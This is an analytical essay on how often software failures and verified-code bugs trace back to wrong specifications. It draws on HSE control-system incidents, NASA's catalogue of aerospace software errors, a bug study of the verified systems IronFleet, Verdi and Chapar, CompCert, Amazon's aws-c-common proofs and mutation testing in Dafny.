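The current edition of HSE's *Out of control* (2003) repeats the incident analysis from the first edition (1995). It describes 12 incidents in detail, including fatal crushing, amputation and microwave injury, and summarises another 22. FMLink's *HSE publication helps FMs keep control systems safe* (2004) gives the percentage of primary causes at each stage of a system's life. The last column here converts those percentages to whole incidents.

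| Stage of the primary cause | Share | Incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | 44% | 15 |
| Changes after commissioning | 20% | 7 |
| Design and implementation | 15% | 5 |
| Operation and maintenance | 15% | 5 |
| Installation and commissioning | 6% | 2 |

These incidents are not a random sample. Jones, in *Computers in Chemical Plant*, says that early in the work, around 1990, HSE inspectors were collecting reports of accidents and incidents that came to their attention. An inspector is more likely to hear about an amputation than about a machine that stopped for no reason and restarted. HSE also wrote the booklet to raise awareness, using cases that show how people could have prevented obvious defects, so it had a reason to prefer incidents with a clear lesson.

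The percentages count only one primary cause per incident, although HSE recorded secondary causes too, so, as in Lutz's count, they depend on which cause in a chain somebody chose. HSE also sorted mistakes by when they happened rather than by kind, so a requirement misunderstood during a later modification would probably go under changes after commissioning. If three of the seven incidents in that category were of this kind, requirements and specification would account for 18 of the 34 incidents, or 53%.

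HSE knew that such judgements can vary. In *Learning from incidents involving electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems*, Bowell, Cleland and Emmet outlined a larger successor to the analysis. They expected that an engineer and a usability expert might assess the causes of one incident differently, and that both views would be equally valid. They also wanted to try their method on typical events, because people notice large disasters and handle them specially.

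### What HSE meant by specification

HSE's specification category combines functional and safety-integrity requirements. A functional requirement states what the control system must do, such as stop a press when someone opens the guard. A safety-integrity requirement states how dependably the system must do it, which might mean fitting a second switch in case the first one sticks.

In the early group of reports, Jones attributes more than 10% of incidents to poor functional requirements and more than 30% to poor safety integrity, such as a lack of back-up or safety devices. If the 15 specification incidents in the final analysis divide in the same ratio, about four of them, or 11% of all 34 incidents, were mainly due to poor functional requirements. This estimate is rough because Jones gives only lower limits and the early group may have had a different mix of causes.

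A proof about the press's program could succeed even if the specification omits the guard or the only switch sticks. The sticking switch also counts as a wrong property, because the proof assumes that the switch works. But many people would call it a hardware failure and might leave it out of a count of requirements errors.

Some later accounts give the 44% a different meaning. *Design and implementation of safety systems* (Hodgins, 2024), an article by a safety expert at an instrument manufacturer, presents it as the share of incidents caused by "incorrect equipment specified for the application". Specifying the wrong equipment, such as the wrong valve, is a much narrower mistake than writing inadequate requirements.

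Only five of the 34 incidents began mainly in design and implementation, the stage that includes writing code. Some of those five probably had nothing to do with code, since Jones's example of a problem at this stage is a component with an inadequate rating. Proofs about code would have prevented few of the 34 incidents, unless many of the seven caused by later changes involved programming mistakes. But HSE studied whole control systems, including switches, wiring and maintenance staff, so this is weak evidence about what goes wrong in software.

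### Fifty-five software incidents

*Historical Aerospace Software Errors Categorized to Influence Fault Tolerance* (Prokop) covers 55 incidents from 1962 to 2023. Two NASA teams spent two years searching mission archives, aviation reports, books, journals and websites. They included every case they could document in which software behaved unexpectedly and different software might, with hindsight, have led to a better outcome. Of the incidents, 49 are in aerospace, including 31 that involved spacecraft. The other six include accidents with radiation-therapy machines and a Facebook outage. Twelve of the 55 were close calls, with no loss of life or mission.

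For each of the 55 incidents, the teams asked whether adding some code could have averted the problem, and they judged that it could have in 22 (40%). They judged nine incidents (16%), all among those 22, to be "unknown-unknowns", meaning that the project could not have discovered the problem beforehand with reasonable effort.

None of the incidents was traced to a compiler, an operating system, a programming language or a development tool. This is mildly reassuring about formal verification, because a proof about source code usually assumes that the compiler translates it correctly.

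The paper attributes 16% of incidents to ordinary programming errors in its abstract and 18% in its results. The 18% figure is correct, since the paper's table classifies ten of the 55 incidents as such errors.

Prokop warns that the root cause of these incidents is not necessarily software. She classified how the software behaved and left for later study why people had programmed it that way. The reasons could include poor understanding of the system, unknown physics or lack of time. She writes that one could even argue that in all 55 cases "the software performed exactly as programmed". The 40% is therefore not the share of incidents caused by requirements errors.

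The classifications also changed over time. *Software Error Incident Categorizations in Aerospace* (Prokop, 2023) covered 47 incidents and attributed 14 of them (30%) to missing code. The later paper has eight more incidents and eight more cases of missing code, but one of the added incidents, a memory problem on the Mars rover Spirit, is not among the missing-code cases. Unless the later paper dropped some of the original 47 incidents, it must have reclassified at least one of them. Prokop's 2024 slides on the same 55 incidents also differ from the later paper on whether a reboot would have fixed two of them, the 2003 North American blackout and the 2021 Facebook outage.

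### Missing code and missing requirements

Prokop decides against treating missing code as a missing requirement, because requirements in practice are far less detailed than they would need to be to prevent many of these errors. Treating it that way would attribute 40% of the incidents to the requirements phase.

Prokop's example is the first overseas deployment of the F-22 fighter, in 2007. As the aircraft crossed the International Date Line, several of their computer systems failed, and the pilots lost navigation and communications. They followed their tanker aircraft back to Hawaii. Prokop asks whether there should have been a requirement that calculations allow for the date line, or whether a realistic test would have been a better way to find the problem.

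This is a sensible point about how engineers should spend their time, but the pilots needed navigation that worked on both sides of the date line, whether or not a document mentioned it. For a proof, the specification's generality matters more than its detail. "The computed position is always within 100 metres of the true position" covers the date line without naming it, and an attempt to prove this of the faulty software would presumably have failed. A long list of requirements for particular routes and manoeuvres could be far more detailed and still leave out a flight across the date line.

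### Ariane 5

On 4 June 1996 the first Ariane 5 rocket veered off course and broke up about 40 seconds after the start of its flight sequence. Its inertial reference system, which measures the rocket's orientation and movement, used software from Ariane 4. One routine in that software was useful only before lift-off, but an Ariane 4 requirement that did not apply to Ariane 5 kept it running for about 40 seconds afterwards.

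The routine calculated a value related to horizontal velocity. Ariane 5 followed a different early path from Ariane 4, so this value became much larger than the software's designers had expected. It was too large for the 16-bit integer the software tried to convert it to, and the specification required the processor to shut down after such an error. The backup unit ran the same software and failed the same way at almost the same moment.

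The Inquiry Board's official report, *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), attributes the loss of guidance to specification and design errors in the inertial system's software. The project had left Ariane 5's trajectory out of the system's specification. Engineers had also examined which conversions might overflow, but left the one that later failed unprotected because they thought its value had a large margin of safety.

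Prokop lists the accident as an ordinary programming error and not as missing code. Calling it a programming error is defensible, since an unprotected conversion is a familiar mistake. Not counting it as missing code is odd, given the question the teams were asking. A few lines of code capping the value at the largest integer that fits would probably have saved the rocket.

Whether a proof would have caught the error depends on what the proof assumed. An attempt to prove that the conversion could not overflow at any velocity would have failed and revealed the problem. A proof that assumed Ariane 4's trajectory would have succeeded, but the move to Ariane 5 would then have made that assumption false, just as larger memories made the binary search proof's assumption false.

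The identical backup did not help because it had the same fault. Prokop recommends that a backup have different requirements as well as different code. She cites an experiment by Brilliant, Knight and Leveson in which several programs written from one specification failed together more often than if their failures had been independent. Verifying two programs against the same wrong property would also leave them at risk of failing together.

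### Mars Polar Lander

NASA lost Mars Polar Lander during its descent in December 1999. The lander's legs had sensors to detect touchdown so that the software could shut off the engines, but the jolt of the legs unfolding much higher up could also trigger them. The software stored this false signal and shut off the engines as soon as it began acting on touchdown signals, about 40 metres above the ground. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Panel Faults NASA's Mars Missions*, the lander would have hit the surface at about 50 miles per hour.

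Investigators had to infer all this because they had no data from the final descent. SpaceNews' *Testimony Before the House Science Committee* lists premature engine shutdown, loss of control and ground too difficult for the lander among the failures that the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) review board considered plausible. An outside panel later concluded that a software flaw was almost certainly responsible.

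Prokop classifies this as missing code in her table. But according to her 2023 report, engineers intended the software to ignore any touchdown signal from before it was due to start using those signals, and someone implemented that logic incorrectly. By that description, the lander had a coding error.

The JPL Special Review Board's *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000) traces the mistake back to the requirements. The system requirements ruled out using the sensor data until the lander was close to the ground. But the software requirements did not describe the false signals, and the software designers did not allow for them. Route Fifty's *Line of missing code doomed Mars spacecraft* (2000), a news report on the investigations, blames missing code and inadequate testing.

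These descriptions could all be true at once, but they have different implications for a proof. If the formal specification had come from the system requirements and clearly stated that early signals must have no effect, the proof would have failed and exposed the error. A proof against a specification based only on the software requirements could well have succeeded.

### Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. On both flights, a faulty sensor gave much too high a reading for the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. A flight-control function called MCAS responded by repeatedly pushing the nose down. Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee, which investigated the first crash, found that Boeing had designed MCAS to rely on a single such sensor and had made incorrect assumptions about how pilots would respond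 to a malfunction.

Prokop lists the crashes as one incident of missing code. That category fits because the aircraft had two of these sensors, and extra code could have compared them. A proof that MCAS met its specification would presumably have succeeded, since the software responded to the reading it received as its designers intended. Of the three examples, this is the clearest case where a proof would have established the wrong property.

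Prokop also classes the 737 MAX as an unknown-unknown, which is much harder to defend. Sensors on the outside of an aircraft do fail, and hazard analysis routinely covers what happens when one does. Prokop calls this category highly subjective. Removing the 737 MAX would only reduce it from nine of the 55 incidents (16%) to eight (15%), although the 737 MAX killed far more people than all the other incidents combined.

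### Recounting the 40%

If another analyst counted Ariane 5 as missing code and Mars Polar Lander as a coding error, the total would still be 22, because one incident would join the group and the other would leave it. Two analysts could therefore agree on 40% while disagreeing about which incidents belong in the group.

Other reasonable changes do alter the total. Six incidents began with an operator's mistaken command, and Prokop counts none of them as missing code. One was the loss of the Soviet Mars probe Phobos 1 in 1988, after a technician left a hyphen out of a command. But Prokop also suggests that software could guard against such mistakes by warning operators of a command's consequences and making them confirm it. That would mean adding code, so by the teams' own question the six incidents arguably count as missing code.

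An analyst who wanted to know what more careful work beforehand could have prevented might instead leave out the nine unknown-unknowns.

| Which incidents count as missing code | Incidents | Share of 55 |
|---|---|---|
| Prokop's 22, without the nine unknown-unknowns | 13 | 24% |
| Prokop's 22 | 22 | 40% |
| Prokop's 22 and the six operator commands | 28 | 51% |
| Prokop's 22, the six operator commands and Ariane 5 | 29 | 53% |

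The 53% is probably the best estimate of the share of incidents in which more code could have helped. The share could be higher, because code to check the data people entered might have prevented some of the incidents that Prokop attributes to wrong data.

None of the four figures is the share of incidents with a wrong requirement or specification. In 1965 the Gemini 5 capsule landed 130 km short because a programmer had entered the Earth's rotation as 360 degrees every 24 hours instead of 360.98. Prokop counts this as a data error, with no missing code, but if the specification also had the wrong number, a proof that the code met the specification would have succeeded. The European satellite CryoSat-1 is among the 22 because its rocket lacked a command to shut down an engine. If the specification called for that command, the error was only in the implementation, and a proof would have caught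 it.

Counting deaths instead of incidents changes the result even more. By Prokop's figures, seven of the 55 incidents killed 403 people, and 351 of them (87%) died in incidents with missing code. Without the 737 MAX deaths, that share falls to 9% (five of 57).

### Errors that caused no incident

Both collections leave out systems that had the same kinds of error but no incident. Ariane 4 flew with the alignment routine that later brought down Ariane 5, but its trajectory kept the value within range. A second lander had the same error as Mars Polar Lander, but engineers corrected it before the second lander flew, as the Los Angeles Times reported.

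These omissions matter because an error's share of incidents depends on both how common the error is and how often it causes harm. Suppose 400 systems have code missing and 600 have some other error. If each system has a 1% chance of an incident, we would expect four incidents from missing code and six from other errors, so missing code would account for 40%. Now suppose only 40 systems have code missing, but each of those has a 10% chance of an incident, and the other 600 are unchanged. We would again expect four incidents and six, so the share would still be 40% even though missing code is only a tenth as common.

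Neither collection includes the number of systems in service, so neither can provide an incident rate. A rate for HSE's control systems would also require the number of incidents that inspectors never learned about.

The same gap makes it hard to tell whether software is becoming more or less safe. Prokop lists nine incidents from 2020 to 2023, as many as in all of the 2010s. Software may have become less safe, but there is also more of it in use, and recent incidents are easier to find online.

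## Three verified distributed systems searched for bugs

Neither HSE nor Prokop looked separately at software with a machine-checked proof, so their collections can't show what still goes wrong in proved code. For *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues spent more than eight months looking for bugs in three research systems with such proofs: IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. They found 16 bugs, including two in specifications and none in the protocols that the proofs covered.

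A distributed system is a group of computers that exchange messages over a network and look to users like a single service. If several machines hold copies of the same data, the service can keep running when one crashes. Such systems are hard to build correctly, because a message can arrive late, twice or not at all, and a machine can fail halfway through a task. None of the three systems is safety-critical, but outsiders had rarely searched verified software of any kind this thoroughly. Fonseca's team knew of only one earlier study like theirs, on compilers.

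### What each team had proved

IronFleet, from Microsoft Research, includes a library that runs copies of a program on several machines. The machines use a protocol called Paxos to agree on the order in which to carry out requests. In *IronFleet*, Hawblitzel, Howell and colleagues proved that the group gives the same outputs as one machine running the program, a property they call linearizability. They also proved that a client (a program that sends requests) eventually gets a reply if it keeps asking. This proof assumes, among other things, that enough of the machines keep running and never run out of memory.

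Verdi, from the University of Washington, does a similar job with a protocol called Raft. A programmer writes a program for one reliable machine, and Verdi converts it into a version that tolerates crashes and lost messages. Wilcox, Woos and colleagues proved this version linearizable in *Verdi*, assuming that every machine carries out the same commands in the same order. Woos, Wilcox and colleagues then proved that assumption in *Planning for Change in a Formal Verification of the Raft Consensus Protocol*. The proof is about 50,000 lines long, for 530 lines of Raft code, and does not establish that clients ever get a reply.

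Chapar stores values under names and keeps copies on several machines. Its proof covers a weaker guarantee, causal consistency, which means that anyone who sees an effect can also see its cause. If Alice uploads a photo and then posts a message about it, Bob should never be able to see the message without also being able to see the photo. Chapar also includes a checker for client programs that rely on this guarantee.

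### What a proof depends on

Verified code needs other software to run it and to check its proof. Fonseca and colleagues concentrated on three places where verified code meets everything else:

- The connecting layer, which they call the shim layer, is ordinary code that passes data between the verified code and the operating system's network and disk functions. The proof assumes that this layer behaves in a certain way.
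- The verification tools include the prover itself, but also the scripts that start it and report whether the proof succeeded.
- The specification is the statement that the tools check the code against.

These interface parts typically total only a few hundred lines. The proofs also depend on the operating system, the hardware and the core of the prover, but the team did not search those for bugs.

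The team read the code and documentation for unstated assumptions, and tested the systems with a program that duplicated and reordered network packets, interrupted disk writes and produced false system errors. Whenever they found a bug in one system, they looked for it in the other two. They also checked the systems for bugs that other people had reported in unverified systems. The developers confirmed every problem the team reported, although IronFleet's developers did not accept that one of the problems was a bug. One member of the team, Xi Wang, had helped to create Verdi, but there is no sign that this made the team lenient, since they found the most bugs in Verdi.

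| Where the bug was | IronFleet | Verdi | Chapar | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connecting layer | 0 | 8 | 3 | 11 |
| Verification tools | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Specification | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Verified protocol | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 4 | 8 | 4 | 16 |

(The paper's text gives the number of tool bugs as four at one point, but it lists three, and so do the slides that Fonseca and colleagues made for the study.)

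### Bugs in the connecting layer and the tools

Nine of the 11 bugs in the connecting layer could make a server crash or hang. Verdi, for example, erased the old snapshot of its data from disk before it had safely written the new one, so a crash between those steps could lose data. Verdi also separated commands with spaces and line breaks but didn't allow for those characters inside a client's data, so a client could hide extra commands in a single request. IronFleet, which had the fewest unverified components of the three, had no bugs in this layer.

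One of the 11 bugs assigned to the connecting layer fits slightly awkwardly there. If a Verdi machine had fallen more than 500,000 requests behind, the lead machine ran out of stack memory while working out what to send it. Verdi had generated the function that crashed from verified code. Fonseca and colleagues assigned the bug to the connecting layer because the proof didn't account for how much memory the running program had, much as the binary search proof ignored integer overflow. They found no mistakes in the protocols, but verified code did fail in this case.

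The tool bugs were all in IronFleet. Its build program stopped reading the prover's output at the line reporting no errors, and missed a later line reporting a crash. After a crash it would accept any program, even one that asserted something false. The copy of the prover supplied with IronFleet also failed to start, because it was a 64-bit program packaged with 32-bit libraries. Someone who installed IronFleet could therefore have seen a report of success when the prover had checked nothing. These bugs were not in the prover's reasoning, so they do not contradict Rushby's remark about false theorems.

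In these systems, gaps in what the proofs covered far outnumber faulty specifications, the reverse of Rushby's ranking. That ranking could still be right for other kinds of software, since these systems do a lot of network and disk work, where unverified code has the most chances to fail.

### Which of the 16 involve a wrong property

The 11 bugs in the connecting layer all arose because the layer did not behave as the verified code required. The layer is software inside the machine and not part of Jackson's environment, so the bugs do not all count as false assumptions about the environment, which would make them wrong properties. Most of them are programming errors in unverified code.

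Two of Chapar's bugs are harder to classify. Its algorithms assumed a reliable network, but its servers exchanged updates by UDP, a protocol that can lose or duplicate packets. If the network delivered an old update a second time, the server applied it again and overwrote newer data. Fonseca and colleagues built a test in which a client could read a reply but not the request that had prompted it, which causal consistency forbids. Chapar's developers answered that the guarantee holds if the network behaves as their proof assumes. The remedies they suggested included changing the code so that servers acknowledge each other's messages, and changing the proof's network model. The bug looks like a coding error under the first remedy and a false assumption under the second. In the other bug, a lost packet blocked later updates.

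The remaining two are specification bugs, which are mistakes or gaps in the property itself. They make up 13% of the 16 bugs, or 25% if the two ambiguous Chapar bugs are included.

The simpler one was in an example client for Chapar, based on the story of Alice and Bob. If Bob sees the message "Uploaded", the program should check that the photo is there. Instead it checked that the message was not empty. The program had just read "Uploaded" in that message, so the check would have passed however badly the store behaved. The developers agreed to correct this clear specification error, which affected one example program and no server.

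### A request that runs twice

Experts disagree about whether IronFleet's specification bug is a bug. IronFleet comes with a simple application that keeps a counter. Suppose the counter is at 5 and a client asks the servers to add 1.

1. The servers add 1, making 6, and send a reply, which the network loses.
2. The client can't tell whether its request or the reply went missing, so it sends the request again.
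3. If the servers detect duplicates, they recognise the request and repeat their earlier reply. The counter stays at 6.
4. If they do not, they treat the request as new, add 1 again and reply with 7.

In the last case, the client requested one addition and got two. If the request had been to pay a bill, the client would have paid it twice. Comparing the servers would not reveal the problem, because every copy of the counter would hold 7.

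IronFleet's servers detected duplicate requests, but the specification did not require them to. It required only outputs that one machine running the program could have produced, and one machine that received the request twice and ran it both times would also reply with 7. Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines of code to turn off duplicate detection, and the altered program still passed verification. They then combined IronFleet's specification with the counter's and proved, with the same tools, that the combined specification allowed a single operation to leave the counter in any state. For example, one request to add 1 could take it from 5 to 1,000.

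The developers replied that linearizability, as they understood it, does not include running each request exactly once. They said they had known the specification left this out, and that the application could filter out duplicates itself. They added a comment to the source code to make the gap clear.

Other researchers use the word "linearizability" differently. Woos and colleagues gave every request in Verdi a unique identifier, and their definition of linearizability relies on those identifiers, so a repeated client request should run only once. Lee, Park and colleagues, in *Implementing Linearizability at Large Scale and Low Latency*, describe a mechanism that runs each request exactly once, and present it as an easy way to make non-linearizable operations linearizable. MIT's lecture notes, *Study of correctness of verified systems*, call IronFleet's omission "probably incorrect", meaning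 that users would not expect it.

If the developers knew about the gap, the specification matched their intent and contains no specification error in the strict sense. It can still be wrong for someone who builds a payment service on IronFleet and assumes that each payment will go through once. That person could easily miss the gap. The specification is only 85 lines long, which Hawblitzel and colleagues give as a reason it is easy to inspect, but Fonseca and colleagues say the omission was not obvious to them at first.

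Turning off part of a program to see whether verification still succeeds is a form of mutation testing, which later tools use more widely to search specifications for faults. The team also wrote a program that made such changes at random. For the three functions they tried, it took an average of 377, 18 and 8,015 attempts to disable duplicate detection without causing verification to fail. They already knew what they were looking for and which functions to change, so finding an unknown gap this way would probably take much longer.

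This gap would not have made IronFleet, as supplied, charge anyone twice, because its programmers had included duplicate detection even though the specification did not require it. A weak specification causes harm only if the code also contains a mistake that the specification fails to rule out. The study suggests that this double protection helps explain why it found no protocol bugs. The protection is weaker when the same misunderstanding affects both the code and the specification, as it could have for some of the errors on Voyager and Galileo but did not in IronFleet.

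### Comparison with unverified systems

To see what goes wrong without proofs, Fonseca and colleagues collected a year of bug reports (March 2015 to March 2016) for four unverified distributed systems. They left out minor bugs and bugs that did not affect correct functioning.

| System | Lines of code | Known bugs | Protocol bugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| LogCabin | 27,000 | 23 | 1 |
| ZooKeeper | 142,000 | 80 | 1 |
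| etcd | 269,000 | 65 | 2 |
| Cassandra | 374,000 | 387 | 8 |
| Total | 812,000 | 555 | 12 |

All four unverified systems had at least one protocol bug, while the team found none in the three verified systems. The team warns against comparing the totals, because the unverified systems have many more features and users, and their bugs came from users' reports rather than a deliberate search. The unverified systems also had 46 bugs in communication, recovery and saving data, which are roughly the jobs where the verified systems' connecting layers failed. Those layers may have been no worse than they would have been without the proofs.

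The contrast in protocol bugs is suggestive, but the numbers are small, with only one such bug each in LogCabin and ZooKeeper. If the verified systems had also averaged one findable protocol bug each, the search would still have had about a 5% chance of finding none in all three. The development of Verdi provides better evidence. While trying to prove their version of Raft correct, Wilcox and colleagues discovered that a complicated series of failures could make servers delete data they had already committed to keeping. They thought ordinary testing was unlikely to produce those failures in that sequence.

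Members of a system safety mailing list discussed the study in April 2017. Faria (2017), in *Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, emphasised that eight months of searching had found no protocol bugs. Derek Jones (2017), who writes the Shape of Code blog, objected in a reply under the same title that the verified systems should be compared with systems checked by other techniques. He asked which technique produces the most reliable software for a given amount of money or effort.

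That is the right comparison for anyone choosing a method, but nobody had made it for these systems. Hawblitzel and colleagues spent 3.7 person-years developing their approach and applying it to two systems, writing about 5,100 lines of working code and 39,000 lines of proof. A team that spent as long testing and reviewing 5,100 lines might also have removed every protocol bug. However, the objection has little bearing on how often a proven property is wrong, because IronFleet's specification would have the same gap whether or not testing removes more bugs for the same effort.

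### What three prototypes can show about prevalence

Unlike the incident collections, the study covers a definite number of systems, which were chosen because they had proofs rather than because they had failed. That should make it possible to calculate what fraction of verified systems have a wrong property, but the answer can be anything from none of the three to all of them.

| What counts as a wrong property | Systems that have one |
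|---|---|
| A server specification that does not say what its developers say they intended | 0 of 3 |
| A server specification with a gap that expert readers did not notice at first | 1 of 3 (IronFleet) |
| Any specification bug on the study's list | 2 of 3 (IronFleet and Chapar) |
| Any of these, or an important guarantee that the developers left unproved | 3 of 3 |

The last row includes Verdi because its developers did not try to prove that clients get replies. A server that never answered would still satisfy what they proved, since it would give no wrong answers. Fonseca and colleagues did not count this as a specification bug, presumably because Woos and colleagues openly left it for future work. Readers can allow for a disclosed gap, but a gap they don't notice leaves them with a false belief about what the proof covers. One in three therefore seems the most useful of the four counts.

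The estimate is still very imprecise. Even if the three systems were a random sample of verified software, one in three would give a 95% confidence interval of 1% to 91% for the true prevalence. They were not a random sample, and the team left out the simpler systems that came with IronFleet and Verdi. MIT lecture notes describe specification problems in two other verified systems. The file system FSCQ had a specification of one operation that did not match what some users expected, and the network controller NetCore had a theorem that did not cover outgoing packets. These examples make it less likely that IronFleet was a rare exception, but they can't improve the estimate, because the notes give them as examples of problems and don't give the number of systems that had none.

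Applying the result to aircraft or pacemakers is harder still. The developers of these prototypes could take their requirements from the research literature, which has had definitions of linearizability and causal consistency for decades. Nobody can look up what an airliner's brakes should do on a wet runway in a tailwind, which suggests that wrong properties would be more common in safety-critical work. But regulators and independent engineers examine safety-critical requirements much more closely than anyone had examined the prototypes' requirements, which should remove some errors. The study gives no way to tell which effect is larger.

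## Specification faults in CompCert, an Amazon library and verified Dafny programs

The three systems that Fonseca's team searched were research prototypes. Other researchers have looked for specification faults in more widely used verified software and in hundreds of small verified programs. They found many more, including several that had gone unnoticed for years.

### CompCert

CompCert is a compiler that translates source code in the language C into instructions for a processor. It comes with a machine-checked proof that, roughly, if CompCert succeeds in compiling a program and the program does nothing that C leaves undefined, the resulting code behaves as the source code does. Someone who proves something about the source code therefore has to trust the compiler less. The company AbsInt sells a commercial version.

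To state that theorem, the developers had to describe formally what C programs mean and what each processor instruction does. Unverified code also runs at the start and end of compilation. It first turns the source text into the structure where the proof begins, and later expands some compound instructions and prints everything as assembly code, the textual form of processor instructions. *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (Monniaux and Boulmé, 2022) examines where errors could still get in and where people have found them, both in CompCert and in other teams' extended versions.

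None of the bugs were in the verified parts. Coq, the proof tool, has had about one critical bug a year, but none of CompCert's known problems came from a false theorem.

Two bugs were in the rules for interpreting C source code. In one case, a program has an outer array *t* of three characters and an inner array *t* of four. It then declares a third array that should be as long as *t*. The C standard requires the inner *t* here, but CompCert used the outer one and made the third array one character too short.

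Most of the bugs were in the expansion and printing of assembly code. For example, CompCert printed the operands of some multiply-and-add instructions in the wrong order. These are coding errors in unverified software, like most of the bugs in Verdi's connecting layer. A few bugs were instead in the processor models, which are part of what the theorem assumes.

On the PowerPC processor, many instructions find data in memory by adding a constant, the offset, to an address. Each of these instructions holds its offset in a field with a fixed number of bits. Silva, Amaral and colleagues note in *DafnyCert* (2026) that CompCert's PowerPC model did not limit the width of this field, so an offset in the model could be any size. Early versions of CompCert sometimes generated offsets too large for the real processor. The proof still held because these instructions worked in the model.

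The assembler, a separate program that turns assembly code into binary, rejected the oversized offsets, so compilation failed rather than producing a wrong program. A different assembler might have dropped the extra bits. A signed 16-bit field holds numbers from −32,768 to 32,767, so an offset of 40,000 would then have become −25,536.

So even for computers, which Michael Jackson considered easier to describe reliably than runways or lift shafts, people can write the description down wrongly.

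The models for three processor families also failed to list some of the registers (small storage slots in the processor) that certain compound instructions overwrite. Monniaux and Boulmé think this never produced wrong code, since CompCert kept no lasting values in those registers. But if a developer had added an optimisation that did, CompCert could have generated wrong code while every proof still held.

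This record counts bugs but has no total or denominator. People have searched hard for bugs in CompCert, partly by compiling randomly generated programs and comparing the results with another compiler's. Some of the bugs they found could have harmed users. On four kinds of processor, a faulty test in the code for copying memory let CompCert silently produce wrong programs, but this was a coding error, not a specification fault. The specification faults in the record, such as the faulty PowerPC model, seem to have done less damage than the ordinary bugs in the unverified parts.

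### Amazon's specifications in C

The aws-c-common library provides basic data structures and utilities for other Amazon Web Services (AWS) software, including an encryption kit. AWS engineers verified the library with CBMC, a tool that converts code into a logical formula and searches for any input, up to a size limit, that makes a check fail. They wrote the specifications in C so that ordinary programmers could read and maintain them.

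Each specification sits in a "unit proof", which looks much like a test. For a function that fetches the item at a given position in a list, the unit proof does the following:

1. It creates a list with arbitrary contents, up to a size limit, and an arbitrary position.
2. It assumes that the list is well formed.
3. It calls the function.
4. It asserts that the position was inside the list if the function reported success, and that the list is still well formed either way.

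A test would try one list and one position, while CBMC checks every list and position within the limit. But a specification written as a program can have bugs like any other program.

For *Verifying Verified Code* (2021), Priya, Zhou and colleagues spent about a year adapting Amazon's proofs to other tools. They reran all 169 unit proofs in SeaHorn, a similar tool, and 153 of them in KLEE, which explores a program's possible paths one by one. They found six specification faults, at least three of them two or more years old.

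| Where the fault was | The mistake |
|---|---|
| Definition of a valid byte buffer | It checked the memory against the length in use instead of the full capacity |
| Helper that compares two strings of bytes | It treated an empty string and an empty buffer as different |
| Check on multiplication | It tested whether adding the numbers would overflow, instead of multiplying them |
| Check on swapping two items in a queue | Its condition could never be true |
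| Assumption about two strings | It described C's own strings instead of the library's |
| Stand-in for a deletion function | It did not update the number of entries |

The assumption about strings was weaker than its author intended, which should do no harm because the proof simply covered more inputs than it needed to. The byte-buffer definition was also too weak, and this is more worrying because it accepted a buffer that was recorded as having room for data but pointed to no memory.

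Priya and colleagues found the byte-buffer fault after SeaHorn reported that some checks had become unreachable. They had assumed that a request for memory always succeeds. When they allowed requests to fail, as can happen on a real computer, one of the proofs failed. Their report led AWS to review all its CBMC proofs, and the review uncovered many other issues. CompCert's proof also assumes that requests for memory always succeed. In theory, a verified optimisation could use that assumption to remove a program's own protection against running out of memory, although Monniaux and Boulmé know of none that does.

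### Proofs that pass by checking nothing

The fault in the queue check is easiest to see in simplified form. The unit proof compared two lists only if one number *a* was less than *b* − 5 and also at least *b* + 5. No number can be both. The author evidently meant "or". In logic, an "if" statement with an impossible condition is true whatever follows it:

$$\forall a, b.\ (a < b - 5 \wedge a \geq b + 5) \Rightarrow Q(a, b)$$

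This holds for any *Q*, even "every list is empty". The tool looks for a run of the program that breaks the check, and since no run reaches the check, it correctly reports success. CBMC's coverage report had shown that this comparison never ran, but apparently nobody acted on it. SeaHorn found the fault because Priya and colleagues had added a test of whether every assertion is reachable.

The deletion fault is harder to spot. Verification slows down when a function calls other complicated functions, so engineers often replace those with stubs, which are simplified stand-ins. AWS did this in its proof of a function that goes through a hash table (a structure for looking up values quickly) and may delete entries. The real deletion function removes an entry and lowers the table's entry count by one, but the stub left the count unchanged. The count therefore could not become wrong in the proof,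 however many entries the program deleted.

When Priya and colleagues put the real functions back, the count could fall below zero and the proof failed. The proof's setup also wrongly allowed a table to start with more entries than its count showed, a mistake the stub had hidden.

AWS corrected the multiplication check so that it called CBMC's built-in overflow test. But compiling the library for CBMC also turns the multiplication function into a call to that test. The proof now compares the test with itself and checks none of the code that customers run.

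Most of these faults in the proofs did not hide faults in the library. But Priya and colleagues found one library function that relies on behaviour C leaves undefined, so it might report that a block of memory contains non-zero values when it is all zeros. CBMC had never examined this function because the proofs had replaced it with a substitute too. Nobody knows whether the problem ever affected a real program.

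In January 2022 Notional Finance, which ran a verified financial program on a blockchain, found a flaw that allowed double spending. *IronSpec*, by Goldweber, Yu and colleagues, reports that the proof passed despite the bug because part of the specification was true of any program, and that manual inspection had missed it.

Three of the six faults counted in aws-c-common were in code that several proofs can share, and the other three each affected a single proof, so the share of faulty unit proofs cannot be calculated as six out of 169 (3.6%). Six is also a minimum, because AWS's own review found more, and Priya and colleagues say they do not know what bugs remain.

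### Mutation testing on a small example

Mutation testing can expose a specification that checks something but not enough, which a test for unreachable checks would miss. The method comes from ordinary software testing, where programmers deliberately break a program to see whether their tests fail. Here, a proof tool takes the place of the tests. Fonseca's team did a version of this when they turned off IronFleet's duplicate detection.

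Amaral, Mendes and Campos (2025), in *MutDafny*, give an example in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker. A program takes two arrays, *a* and *b*, and should return all the items that occur in both. It goes through the first array and adds an item to the result whenever the second array contains it too. The specification includes this condition:

$$\forall x.\ x \in \text{result} \Rightarrow (x \in a \wedge x \in b)$$

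If we delete the step that adds items to the result, the altered program, called a mutant, always returns an empty list. Dafny still accepts it, because an empty list contains no items that break the condition. The mutant has "survived", a sign that the specification is too weak. Changing the one-way arrow to a two-way arrow requires every item that is in both arrays to be in the result, so Dafny rejects the mutant.

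Not every survivor reveals a fault. For example, if a loop counts up from zero in steps of one, a tool might change "continue while *i* is less than 10" to "continue while *i* is not 10". The program still does the same thing, so the proof should pass. Somebody has to work out which survivors do reveal faults, and this takes most of the human effort.

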